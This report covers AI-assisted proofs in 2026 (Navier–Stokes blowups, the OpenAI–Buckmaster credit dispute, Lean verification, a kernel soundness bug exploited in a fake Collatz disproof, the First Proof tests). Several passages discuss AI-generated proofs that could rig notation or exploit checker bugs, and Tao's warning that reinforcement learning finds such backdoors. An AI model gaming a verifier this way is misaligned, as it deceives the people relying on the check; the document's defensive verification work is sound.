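| Euler in three dimensions (a fluid without viscosity) | Just under one and a half derivatives in space |
| Porous medium in two dimensions (a fluid seeping through sand) | Every derivative in space, but no proof of smoothness in time |
| Boussinesq in two dimensions | About 1.15 derivatives in space |
| Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity | Slightly more than one derivative in space |

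A function with one and a half derivatives behaves like |x|^1.5, which has a continuous slope everywhere but an infinite second derivative at zero. The full title of *Finite-time singularity via multi-layer degenerate pendula for the 2D Boussinesq equation* (Córdoba, Laín-Sanclemente and Martínez-Zoroa, 2025) includes the exact limit for the Boussinesq force.

They also had no result for Navier–Stokes with its full viscosity. Friction damps a ripple of frequency λ at a rate of νλ², where ν is the viscosity. With ν = 1, the ripple above with λ = 10¹⁶ would grow at a rate of about 3 but decay at a rate of 10³², so friction would stop this form of the cascade immediately.

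### What Alpöge and Buckmaster did, and with what help

Just before midnight on 7 September, Buckmaster announced that he and Alpöge had blowups with fully smooth forces for the porous-medium, Boussinesq and three-dimensional Euler equations. They believed they also had one for Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, but had not finished checking it in Lean.

In their porous-medium paper, *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing*, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026) make the force smooth by attaching a number β to each layer. They keep the layer's error tiny in all derivatives up to order 1/(4β) − 10, counting derivatives in space and time together. That covers 10 derivatives when β is 1/80 and 30 when it is 1/160. They halve β whenever they have enough control over the earlier layers, so every derivative is eventually covered. Córdoba and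 Martínez-Zoroa had predicted that the force could also be smooth in time, but had not proved it.

The Boussinesq paper needed a new way to prepare each layer because a grown ripple carries a shearing flow that disturbs the next one. Alpöge and Buckmaster rotate the whole pattern so that gravity briefly works against the ripple, which removes its rotation but leaves its steep temperature gradient. In the earlier construction by Córdoba and his co-authors, some of the rotation remained.

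Both papers describe how their authors used models. For the porous-medium result, Claude picked out the key elements of the earlier proof and reproduced the argument. Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, then wrote most of the text and kept track of the constants, "under the strict direction of the authors". Claude's first version was overcomplicated, and Alpöge and colleagues simplified it with their own ideas, some from another branch of fluid mathematics. They wrote nearly all of the introduction themselves.

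Claude seems to have done more in the later results. Alpöge and Buckmaster gave it ideas from their porous-medium work and tried various starting forms for the solution with it until they had their first blowup on 15 August. They verified it in Lean a week later. They called the first write-up the worst "in the history of mathematics" and spent the following weeks making it readable, trying several proofs in the process. Buckmaster apologized that one of the papers was still "AI slop".

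The specialists chose the program, supplied ideas from their own papers and rejected proofs they disliked. They give Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the main intellectual credit for the strategy. Even so, Buckmaster described nearly a year of slow progress before a breakthrough that took weeks, and the specialists' judgment did not change that much in August.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI gave its account on 8 September, in the announcement that Willison linked to and quoted. The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and they decided to try the model on every open problem on the prize list and a few others. They set up groups of agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. Different groups received different versions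 of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some got versions A and B, and others got C and D.

The researchers also set some "easier" problems, including whether a fluid without viscosity, described by the Euler equations, can blow up when no outside force acts on it. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that it can, which surprised OpenAI. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other prize problems, and put the Euler result into their prompts. They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

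Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They later used Codex to collect each group's most useful insights and passed these on in follow-up prompts. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance and had about 10,000 agents running at once.

The proof arrived on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. The Euler run took about 50 of the 88 hours, so the concentrated work on Navier–Stokes lasted at most about 38. Work on the problem produced about 130 billion output tokens (a token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word), or nearly 800 million per manuscript page. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, put the cost at several million dollars.

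On this account, no person contributed a step of the proof. People made several decisions that affected whether the agents would find one.

### Buckmaster's account

Buckmaster's statement, published before OpenAI's announcement, describes what he and Alpöge had heard privately. He wrote that OpenAI at first told Alpöge there had been "very little human input" and showed Buckmaster a prompt that seemed to contain only the problem. As members of OpenAI's team sent corrections, he learned that a whole team had worked on the problem, tried several approaches, and started the model on easier problems, including Euler. Someone had also used Codex to write the prompt.

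OpenAI's announcement contains nearly all of this, but not the origin of the prompt, so the two sides agree on most of what happened. The phrase "very little human input" is fair if it covers only the mathematics that people typed in, but misleading if it also covers their decisions.

When a person asks Codex to write a prompt, the person's request could contain a suggestion that nobody reading the finished prompt would recognize as human. A prompt without human mathematics can also contain a lot of machine mathematics, as the later Navier–Stokes prompts did once they included the Euler result.

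The accounts may differ on the order of OpenAI's work. Buckmaster understood that it had begun with the unforced problem, while OpenAI says it gave all the official versions to separate groups. Both could be true if the groups working on A and B started first. The order matters because a late switch to the forced versions would look more like a reaction to news about the pair's work. Dated prompts would settle this. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of its prompts, but according to *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), a paper on searching for blowups without a force, OpenAI's manuscripts on Euler and Navier–Stokes "describe no method".

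### Did the pair's work influence the proof?

OpenAI admits that a rumour prompted its work, and it later realized the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was "curious if ours could do it too". The rumour was wrong, since the pair had not solved a prize problem.

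OpenAI denies any closer influence and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* quotes Bubeck telling reporters, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof." The only influence OpenAI does not rule out is through training on de-identified usage data, which it considers unlikely.

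Buckmaster was concerned about the choice of problem as well as the drafts in Codex. He and Alpöge had quietly chosen the forced version, which he thought almost nobody else was working on, and he did not believe a model would arrive at it in a few days from the problem statement alone. He says he does not know whether OpenAI used his and Alpöge's data or how its model worked, and that he is not accusing anyone.

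The choice of the forced version is weak evidence of a leak, because some agents would work on it anyway if all four official statements were handed out. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were also public, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Other specialists saw the forced problem as a natural target too. Terence Tao wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, a post about the pair's results on his blog What's new, that mathematicians now widely expected blowup in the forced problem to be possible. Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup* reports that Tao thought the pair's method was, in principle, not far from Navier–Stokes.

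The Euler results are evidence against copying. A model that had learned from the pair's drafts would be more likely to reproduce their theorem, which uses a force. OpenAI's agents proved the unforced version, and Bubeck said they did it by totally different means.

Opinions differ on how similar OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is to the pair's. Howlett wrote that the two use similar methods, and Quanta Magazine wrote that both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, but Altman said the approaches appeared to be different. These journalists and executives all commented within a day or so of the release, so the proof itself is a better guide.

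OpenAI's solution is a single vortex that spirals inward and becomes thinner. With a millionth of a time unit left before the blowup, its core is about a thousandth as wide as it was with one unit left. The fluid there moves roughly a thousand times as fast, but the core holds less than two thousandths of the energy. The core nearly satisfies the equations by itself, but keeping the flow going in the ring where it joins the calmer fluid outside would take an infinite force.

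The agents solved this by adding pulses, which are ripples that run all the way around the vortex. The pulses draw energy from the shear in the ring and grow until viscosity damps them out. While they last, they carry momentum across the ring, which replaces the infinite force. Two families of pulses are needed because both the rotating and the vertical motion are out of balance. As the blowup approaches, finer and finer pulses take over.

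Like the cascade, OpenAI's proof uses ripples that grow from an instability, on infinitely many scales, and leave a remainder for the force to absorb. But in the cascade, each ripple is the background for the next, and the ripples themselves become the singularity. In OpenAI's proof, the vortex blows up and the ripples only keep the force smooth.

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University have since published a two-part exposition of the proof and then a shorter argument, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026). In the shorter argument, they credit OpenAI with two ideas that they keep: a way to cancel five mismatches between the core and the outer flow without disturbing the rest of the vortex, and a set of conditions under which the two families of pulses can supply exactly the missing momentum. They mention Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers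 only among results on related equations. OpenAI's manuscript does not cite Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa, although its 16 references include a paper that Buckmaster co-wrote in 2019.

Lei and Ren's reading makes it unlikely that the proof is the cascade in another form, though they were not writing about credit. The proof probably owes Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa something more general. They had shown that forced blowups were worth pursuing, and Fefferman called them the heroes of the story.

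A more diffuse influence through training data is much harder to rule out. The dates allow it, because the pair had their breakthrough on 15 August, nearly two weeks before OpenAI began training the new model. Mills reports that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default and that users of personal accounts can opt out, so a lot depends on what kind of account the pair used. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, concluded on 13 September that no evidence proves that the pair's private work was used to train the model. Comparing the proofs cannot settle this, because training on a draft could make a model slightly better at such problems without leaving a recognizable trace.

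### What a prompt without mathematics leaves out

Even if nobody at OpenAI typed any mathematics of their own into a prompt, people contributed to the result in other ways, only some of which need a mathematician.

- A reason to think the problem is solvable. The rumour gave OpenAI a reason to spend millions of dollars that week. Passing on a rumour takes no mathematics, though this one existed only because two mathematicians had made progress.
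- The exact question. Copying Fefferman's four statements is easy, but writing them took an expert, and his decision to allow a force mattered a great deal. Lei and Ren show that the force in such a blowup can be as small as one likes. They also report a theorem by Peter Constantin, Mihaela Ignatova and Vlad Vicol that rules out one kind of blowup in a shrinking core when the force satisfies a condition stricter than smoothness. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a blowup with no force at all, so the prize problem's most disputed feature turned out to be unnecessary.
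- A ladder of easier problems. Setting Euler first was a mathematical choice, but a standard one that any specialist, and probably any current model, would suggest.
- The decision to concentrate. When the Euler proof came in, somebody had to see that it made Navier–Stokes more promising than the other prize problems. A Lean check could have told a layperson that the Euler proof was correct, but not what else it might be good for. Of all the steps in OpenAI's account, this is the one where expert direction probably mattered most.
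- Moving ideas between groups. Codex picked out the insights, so the staff may have done little more than decide when to ask. If they edited what Codex chose, or dropped approaches they thought hopeless, they were doing a supervisor's job. OpenAI does not describe this step in enough detail to tell.
- The model, the compute and the switch to a newer version partway through. This is work for engineers and for whoever pays the bill.
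- Earlier mathematics, in the training data and in the stored copy of the internet. Many mathematicians produced it, but none of them had to be present during the run.
- The match between the formal statement and the real problem. Lean confirmed that the agents had proved a particular statement about fluids. Someone who understands both Lean and Fefferman's text still has to confirm that it is the statement he wrote.

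## What a Lean check shows about a proof and its origin

GPT-6 Astra formalized OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in Lean in 17 hours, and volunteers certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis about a day after Alpöge released it. Nobody had to understand either argument before it was checked. How much we can trust such a result depends on how Lean checks a proof and what people still have to read.

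### Statements, proofs and the kernel

In Lean, the claim that the first n odd numbers add up to n² can look like this:

```
theorem sum_odds (n : ℕ) : ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ k ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

The formal statement comes before `:=`, and the proof comes after it. The proof has two cases. When n is 0, both sides are 0, and `simp`, a command that simplifies expressions, proves them equal. When n is k + 1, the proof assumes the claim for k, named `ih`. It splits off the last odd number, 2k + 1, replaces the rest of the sum with k², and uses `ring` to check that k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)².

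Commands such as `simp` and `ring` generate longer proofs in Lean's basic language, where every statement is a type (a description of a kind of object) and a proof is an object of that type. A proof of "A implies B", for example, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel checks a proof by mechanically confirming that the object has the right type. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. It does not matter whether the commands contain errors or an unreliable model wrote them, because the kernel should reject a bad proof.

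Besides its built-in rules, Lean has three standard axioms, which proofs can use as starting points. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an element from any collection that is not empty. The third makes two objects equal if we have chosen to count them as the same, as we do with 1/2 and 2/4. Authors can also add their own axioms, including the very theorem they want to prove, and can write `sorry` wherever a proof is missing. Lean treats `sorry` as an extra axiom, so a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem reveals both. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends running that command and looking for anything beyond the standard three.

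Most authors also import Mathlib, which saves them from defining integrals or the zeta function again, and saves readers from checking those definitions.

### Does the formal statement match the claim?

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London lists four questions to settle before concluding that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. The first is whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper.

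Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. He writes it in Lean as the claim that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the definition, because a false statement can be well formed, but it would reject any proof of the statement. Adding the conditions that a, b and c are not 0 repairs it.

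This kind of mistake cannot produce a fake proof of Fermat's theorem, but it could mislead someone who asked a model to prove or refute the statement, since the refutation takes one line. The opposite kind is more dangerous. If the person who wrote the statement tried to exclude zero but typed a < 0 instead of a > 0, the statement would cover no cases, because no natural number is below 0, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of it.

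For the Riemann hypothesis this part was easy, because Mathlib already contained the statement and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. It uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and the trivial zeros start at −2. It excludes s = 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but Mathlib has to assign it a value since Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

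Other theorems take far more reading.

| Theorem | What a reader has to check beyond Mathlib |
| --- | --- |
| Riemann hypothesis | Nothing, since Mathlib contains the statement |
| No zeros of the zeta function with real part above 7/8 | A statement of nine lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (a statement only, without a proof) | More than 10,000 lines |

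The theorem about 7/8 comes from OpenAI's October release. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) think a statement that short leaves little room for rigging. The other two rows come from Buzzard.

The classification of finite simple groups is the hardest case so far in which a proof exists. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem lists all of them, as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. Axiom Math reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) that dozens of AI agents directed by its staff had turned a human proof of about 15,000 pages into Lean in 24 days. The Lean statement is a few lines long, but it depends on Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library that supplies definitions Mathlib lacks, including those of most sporadic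 groups. Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no valid proof could exist. This reasoning is weaker against a definition that is too broad. If one entry accidentally described every simple group, the theorem would become easy to prove. That seems unlikely here, since Axiom says the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, which would hardly have happened if the agents had found a shortcut, but somebody should still read the 5,600 lines.

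Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has put into Lean, has a similar warning on its front page. The kernel has checked the code, but people still have to verify that the formal statements match the papers.

### Does the code compile?

Compiling a Lean project means running all of its files so that the kernel checks each one. This is routine for most projects, but when Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer quickly ran out of memory. He had put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for anything until he saw the project compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

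The Riemann proof is larger still, with 175,187 modules (separate files). Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all of them without errors on the day Alpöge announced the proof (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). He ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but he published logs and digital fingerprints of the files, so readers don't have to take his word for the outcome. By the next day, according to the Lean community blog, dozens of people had compiled the library and got the same exported proof.

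Size may become a more serious obstacle. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that one recent project has more than 50 million lines and that people are proposing libraries of over a billion. Independent programs for rechecking proofs cannot yet handle libraries that large.

### Does the code prove that statement?

Lean code can compile and still prove something other than what it seems to. Lean lets authors define new notation and write programs that run during compilation, so a dishonest author could change what a familiar symbol means and make a line that looks like the Riemann hypothesis stand for something easier. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones and recommends *Comparator* for them.

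To use Comparator, a person writes the statement in a new file that imports only trusted material and puts `sorry` where the proof should go. Comparator builds the submitted project in a sandbox and exports the proof as plain data. It then compares the exported theorem with the trusted statement and runs the proof through one or more kernels. It does both outside the sandbox, where the project's code cannot interfere.

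Volunteers wrote such a file for the Riemann proof, containing five theorems that include the hypothesis itself and the version for Dirichlet L-functions. Two independently written tools, Comparator and a comparison mode in a newer checker called con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly these statements. Sutherland found that the five theorems rely only on the three standard axioms.

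### Is the proof valid?

All of this assumes that the kernel rejects bad proofs, but in July 2026 it accepted one. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that an AI had helped to produce. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, but the kernel accepted it only because of a bug.

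de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. Lean lets authors define a type by listing the ways to build its members. A tree, for example, can be a node with a list of smaller trees attached. Here the type being defined (trees) appears inside another type (lists), and the kernel handles such nested definitions by generating an extra type behind the scenes. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its parts mentioned, the parameter vanished from the extra type and the kernel never checked it. Kumar's file hid a malformed expression there. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught it, so the file had to bypass the front end and pass the definition straight to the kernel.

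Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of False, a statement that should have no proof. Any statement follows from False, so the same trick could have "proved" the Riemann hypothesis or its negation. De Moura's team pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

The file had also passed nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust and that many people use as a second check. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel had not, but it had an unrelated bug. A fix for that bug had come out a week before the report about Lean, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

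Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, says in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares storing complete proofs for rechecking to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. He prefers an older design, in which a small protected part of the program creates theorems and nobody needs to store the proofs.

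Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel and had found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. This partly answers Paulson. It was a successful test, but nobody had used the mistakes in a published proof, so it was not yet the real catch he asked for. Still, the only known proof to get past both checkers needed a separate bug in each.

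AI makes such bugs matter more. Terence Tao, whom de Moura quotes, warned that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, "is just so good at finding these backdoors". So far people seem to have anticipated this danger without encountering it. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to, though he would not know of attempts that nobody noticed.

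### A checker with its own proof

Breitner wanted a checker that came with a proof that it never accepts anything false. Another such project, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had been under way for years, but Breitner did not want to wait for it. On 30 July he described a different idea to Claude, a checker that would justify each step in the language of set theory. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow, and he abandoned it. He kept one by-product, a tool that rebuilds Lean's complicated types, including the nested ones behind the July bug, from five simple ones.

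His second attempt, con-leche, comes with one proof about the whole program instead of justifying each step as it runs. The proof interprets Lean's expressions as sets, so "7 is a natural number" becomes "the set for 7 belongs to the set of natural numbers". Everything con-leche accepts holds in that interpretation. False becomes the empty set, which has no members, so nothing can count as a proof of it.

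Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which is slightly circular, because con-leche is supposed to catch that kernel's mistakes. This would matter only if Claude's proof itself exploited a kernel bug and Breitner, who was looking for exactly that, missed it. A fault in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program is a more ordinary risk. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler fault would now have to affect both versions to go unnoticed, which is unlikely.

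The proof also relies on the assumption that set theory is consistent, because no consistent system as strong as Lean can prove its own consistency. Most mathematicians make a similar assumption. Lean's logic is as strong as the usual axioms of set theory plus infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sets too large for the usual axioms to guarantee. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that Lean can prove a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers exactly when that stronger set theory can. The Riemann hypothesis can be put in this form, so its Lean proof implies that a proof in the stronger set theory also exists.

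Several checkers have now accepted Alpöge's proof. Con-leche accepted its 1.47 million declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large machine, and nanoda took about 28 minutes. Lean4lean accepted every module, although five calculations needed a higher time limit. An older copy of con-leche could neither accept nor reject the proof because it did not support one type that the proof uses. Lean's official kernel was still checking the exported proof when Sutherland updated his page on the evening of 20 November, and the Lean community blog listed it among the successful checkers the next day. The checkers are written in different programming languages, and two of them have correctness proofs. Few, if any, mathematical proofs this long seem to have been tested as thoroughly.

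### OpenAI's October release

Few AI results have received that much attention. OpenAI says the average result in its 722 papers of 6 October took as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. By their count, OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems in the release and special cases of another 27%. The claimed full solutions cover about 6% of the 4,000 problems it tried. The theorem about 7/8 did not come from the standard procedure and probably cost much more.

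OpenAI did not claim that Lean had checked everything. Its repository notes warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of the papers on theoretical computer science and related fields. Counts of how many papers came with Lean code vary a lot.

| Source | Date | Count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actu Alt Plus, a French news site | 8 October | 162 of 722 papers checked in Lean (22%) |
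| Leech and colleagues | 10 October | 42% with a complete Lean proof, apparently of the 372 groups (about 156) |
| Buzzard, in his introduction | 12 November | Around 45% of 722 papers with some Lean code (about 325) |
| Buzzard, later in the same post | 12 November | 290 theorems with Lean code (equal to 40% of 722) |

The two October figures, including the one in Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), are close, and both count finished checks. Buzzard's are higher partly because he counts any Lean code, and perhaps also because OpenAI had promised to keep adding formalizations. He does not explain why his two totals differ by about 35, but he may have counted papers in one and theorems in the other. By every count, more than half of the 722 papers had no complete Lean proof.

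Buzzard found that in about 38 of the 290 cases, the Lean code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published whatever formalizations it had at the time. Without those 38, about 252 cases remain, or 35% of the papers. Leech and colleagues reported that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that any of the formal statements matched the papers. A month later Buzzard wrote that in many cases nobody had done his tests systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures.

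OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean catches such errors. Three papers picked at random would all come from the 55% without code about one time in six, and because these three share an error, they hardly count as separate cases.

Papers without Lean code can also inherit mistakes from each other. The 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new papers from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either by 10 October. In a Lean proof, any result used without proof would have to appear as an explicit assumption in the statement or in the list of axioms.

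The release includes even less information about how the model found the proofs. OpenAI published the prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten of them. For the rest, outsiders have only the company's word that a model did the work from a short prompt. A Lean file would look the same if a mathematician had supplied the key lemma.

### What changes when anyone can check

For the Riemann proof, the kernels checked an exported file of about 62 gigabytes. The file contains definitions, statements and proof steps, but no record of whether Alpöge or Claude proposed any of them. A check can still affect credit indirectly, because it changes who a proof needs.

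Ernest Ryu had to check each of ChatGPT's attempts himself, but agents that use Lean can check whether a step is sound without an expert. This removes one job from the expert, though some would say it also shifts credit from the model to Lean. In Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem, agents submitted thousands of small theorems to a shared platform. Because Lean checked the proofs, an agent could build on another's theorem without having to trust the agent that proved it.

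Authors benefit in a similar way. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), the mathematician Mitchell Taylor writes about checking his own research and gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify a paper. Buzzard, who published the post on his blog, added that he would not have believed it in 2024.

Lean checking may help outsiders the most. Somebody without a university position who claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis used to need an expert willing to read the proof, and experts had good reasons to refuse. If the proof is in Lean, the expert can instead compare the statement it proves with Mathlib's, and the author's reputation does not matter. Sutherland's fastest method checks Alpöge's proof in under four minutes on 64 threads, using about 50 gigabytes of memory.

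This works best for famous problems whose statements are already in Mathlib. If a theorem needs new definitions, an outsider still has to persuade someone competent to read them, and for the finite simple groups even a well-funded company has not yet managed that. Using current software also matters, since two kernels accepted Kumar's file for three days.

### Formalizing is not discovering

A Lean check reveals little about originality, as a run on Fermat's Last Theorem shows. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, though they sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement. Over eleven days in August, a team of Claude agents produced 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. The resulting proof relies only on the three standard axioms, and both Comparator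 and nanoda accepted it.

Nobody considers this a stronger case of machine discovery than the Riemann hypothesis, even though people contributed less to the prompt, because the agents followed a proof that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor had published in 1995. That proof supposes that Fermat's equation has a solution and uses it to build an elliptic curve, now called a Frey curve. Wiles's method shows that the curve is modular, meaning that it corresponds to a certain highly symmetric function. A theorem of Ken Ribet then implies that such a function exists at a level where there are none, so the solution cannot exist. The agents also started from other people's Lean code, adapting 106 files from two earlier projects. One of these was at Imperial College London, and the agents followed its detailed plan for the opening step.

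Anthropic chose the problem, and Wiles and his predecessors had supplied the approach and the decisive ideas. Claude worked out the details, and Lean checked the proof.

Working out the details took more than copying, though. A published proof leaves out many steps that experts consider obvious, and the agents sometimes had to work these out themselves. On the fifth day, Claude got stuck on a step in a theorem of Barry Mazur's that the proof needs, then noticed that it could replace the geometry with an algebraic method due to John Milnor. The next day, after a remark from a human reviewer, it had to reread the finished statements to work out which of Mazur's arguments it had used, which would have been unnecessary if it had simply transcribed a paper. It concluded that the argument was one from 1977, not the better-known one from 1978.

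The agents also faced Buzzard's first question in their own project. Lean checks proofs but doesn't detect whether an unproved statement is false, so an agent could waste days trying to prove a false one. Other agents therefore usually checked each statement before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. The agents also corrected each other's reasoning. On the third day, one agent told another that a claim about the denominators in a certain series was wrong. The second agent worked through an example, agreed, and abandoned its planned approach.

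Claude did all this with a known proof to follow, and its estimates suggest how much that helped. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening. Nobody can make such an estimate for an open problem, because nobody knows whether the approach will work.

Yet both Lean libraries have more than ten million lines and rely on the same three axioms, and several kernels accept both. Only a comparison with the literature shows that one contains a new proof and the other a proof from the 1990s. Lean would also have accepted the ten Erdős solutions that Thomas Bloom recognized as already in print, if somebody had formalized them.

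## What models achieve when mathematicians are kept out

The most direct way to learn what a model can do alone is to give it problems without any help from mathematicians, because a finished proof does not show who had its ideas. Few of the famous results of 2026 were produced this way. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, calls its ten results "a selection". Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI put the cost of each at under $2,000 but did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without success. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, raises the same objection to such announcements in general, and adds that readers cannot tell how much mathematicians guided the work.

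A success picked out afterwards can show that something is possible. *About FrontierMath* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, treats the unit-distance result as such an "existence proof". Measuring how often models succeed requires fixing the list of problems first and counting the failures. Epoch AI has listed 50 open problems, graded by how much mathematicians think a solution would matter. Each model gets four runs per problem, with at most a million tokens of output per run, and a mathematician confirms a solution before it enters the headline count. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, and in July it removed two because their checking programs could not reliably recognize a correct answer.

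### Ten unpublished questions

In February, anyone could take a week to try the ten First Proof questions, each with an unpublished proof of at most five pages. The rules excluded mathematical help from people, but the organizers did not enforce them, and nobody graded the answers formally.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that an internal model, still in training, probably solved five of the ten problems. OpenAI had also believed its answer to a sixth until the organizers and other mathematicians found it wrong. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier. After experts commented on some of the proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. They also passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. None of this necessarily added a mathematical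 idea. But choosing which strategies the model should retry influences how it approaches the problem, so it counts as expert direction if the person choosing is a specialist.

Google said its agent, Aletheia, worked without human intervention, and titled its paper *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos claimed to have solved two problems, but their proofs were still being audited when they wrote. One of the two was not among OpenAI's five, so if all these proofs hold up, they and OpenAI solved six different problems between them. The first lesson for other researchers in *Takeaways* was that "one prompt isn't enough".

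These accounts are hard to compare because each team described its own conduct. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organizers found some of the answers nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much the AI had done without guidance from mathematicians. They decided to run the next test themselves.

### When the organizers ran the test

The second round took place from 28 May to 1 June. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, accepted only programs that call publicly available models. They ran each program on rented computers they controlled, gave it all ten problems, and allowed 24 hours with no further contact. They then published the answers and logs. They describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed", whereas they could only describe it as "not verified" for February.

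The ten questions came from working mathematicians who had unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. Before the test, the contributors tried their questions on several weaker models with a 30-minute limit, and the organizers dropped one question because a model's reply immediately reduced it to a known result. None of those models solved any of the ten remaining questions, so the final list leans toward questions that are hard to solve quickly.

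Thirty specialists refereed the answers, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mistake counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without checking the correction.

| System | Answers that passed | Cost of the whole run |
| --- | --- | --- |
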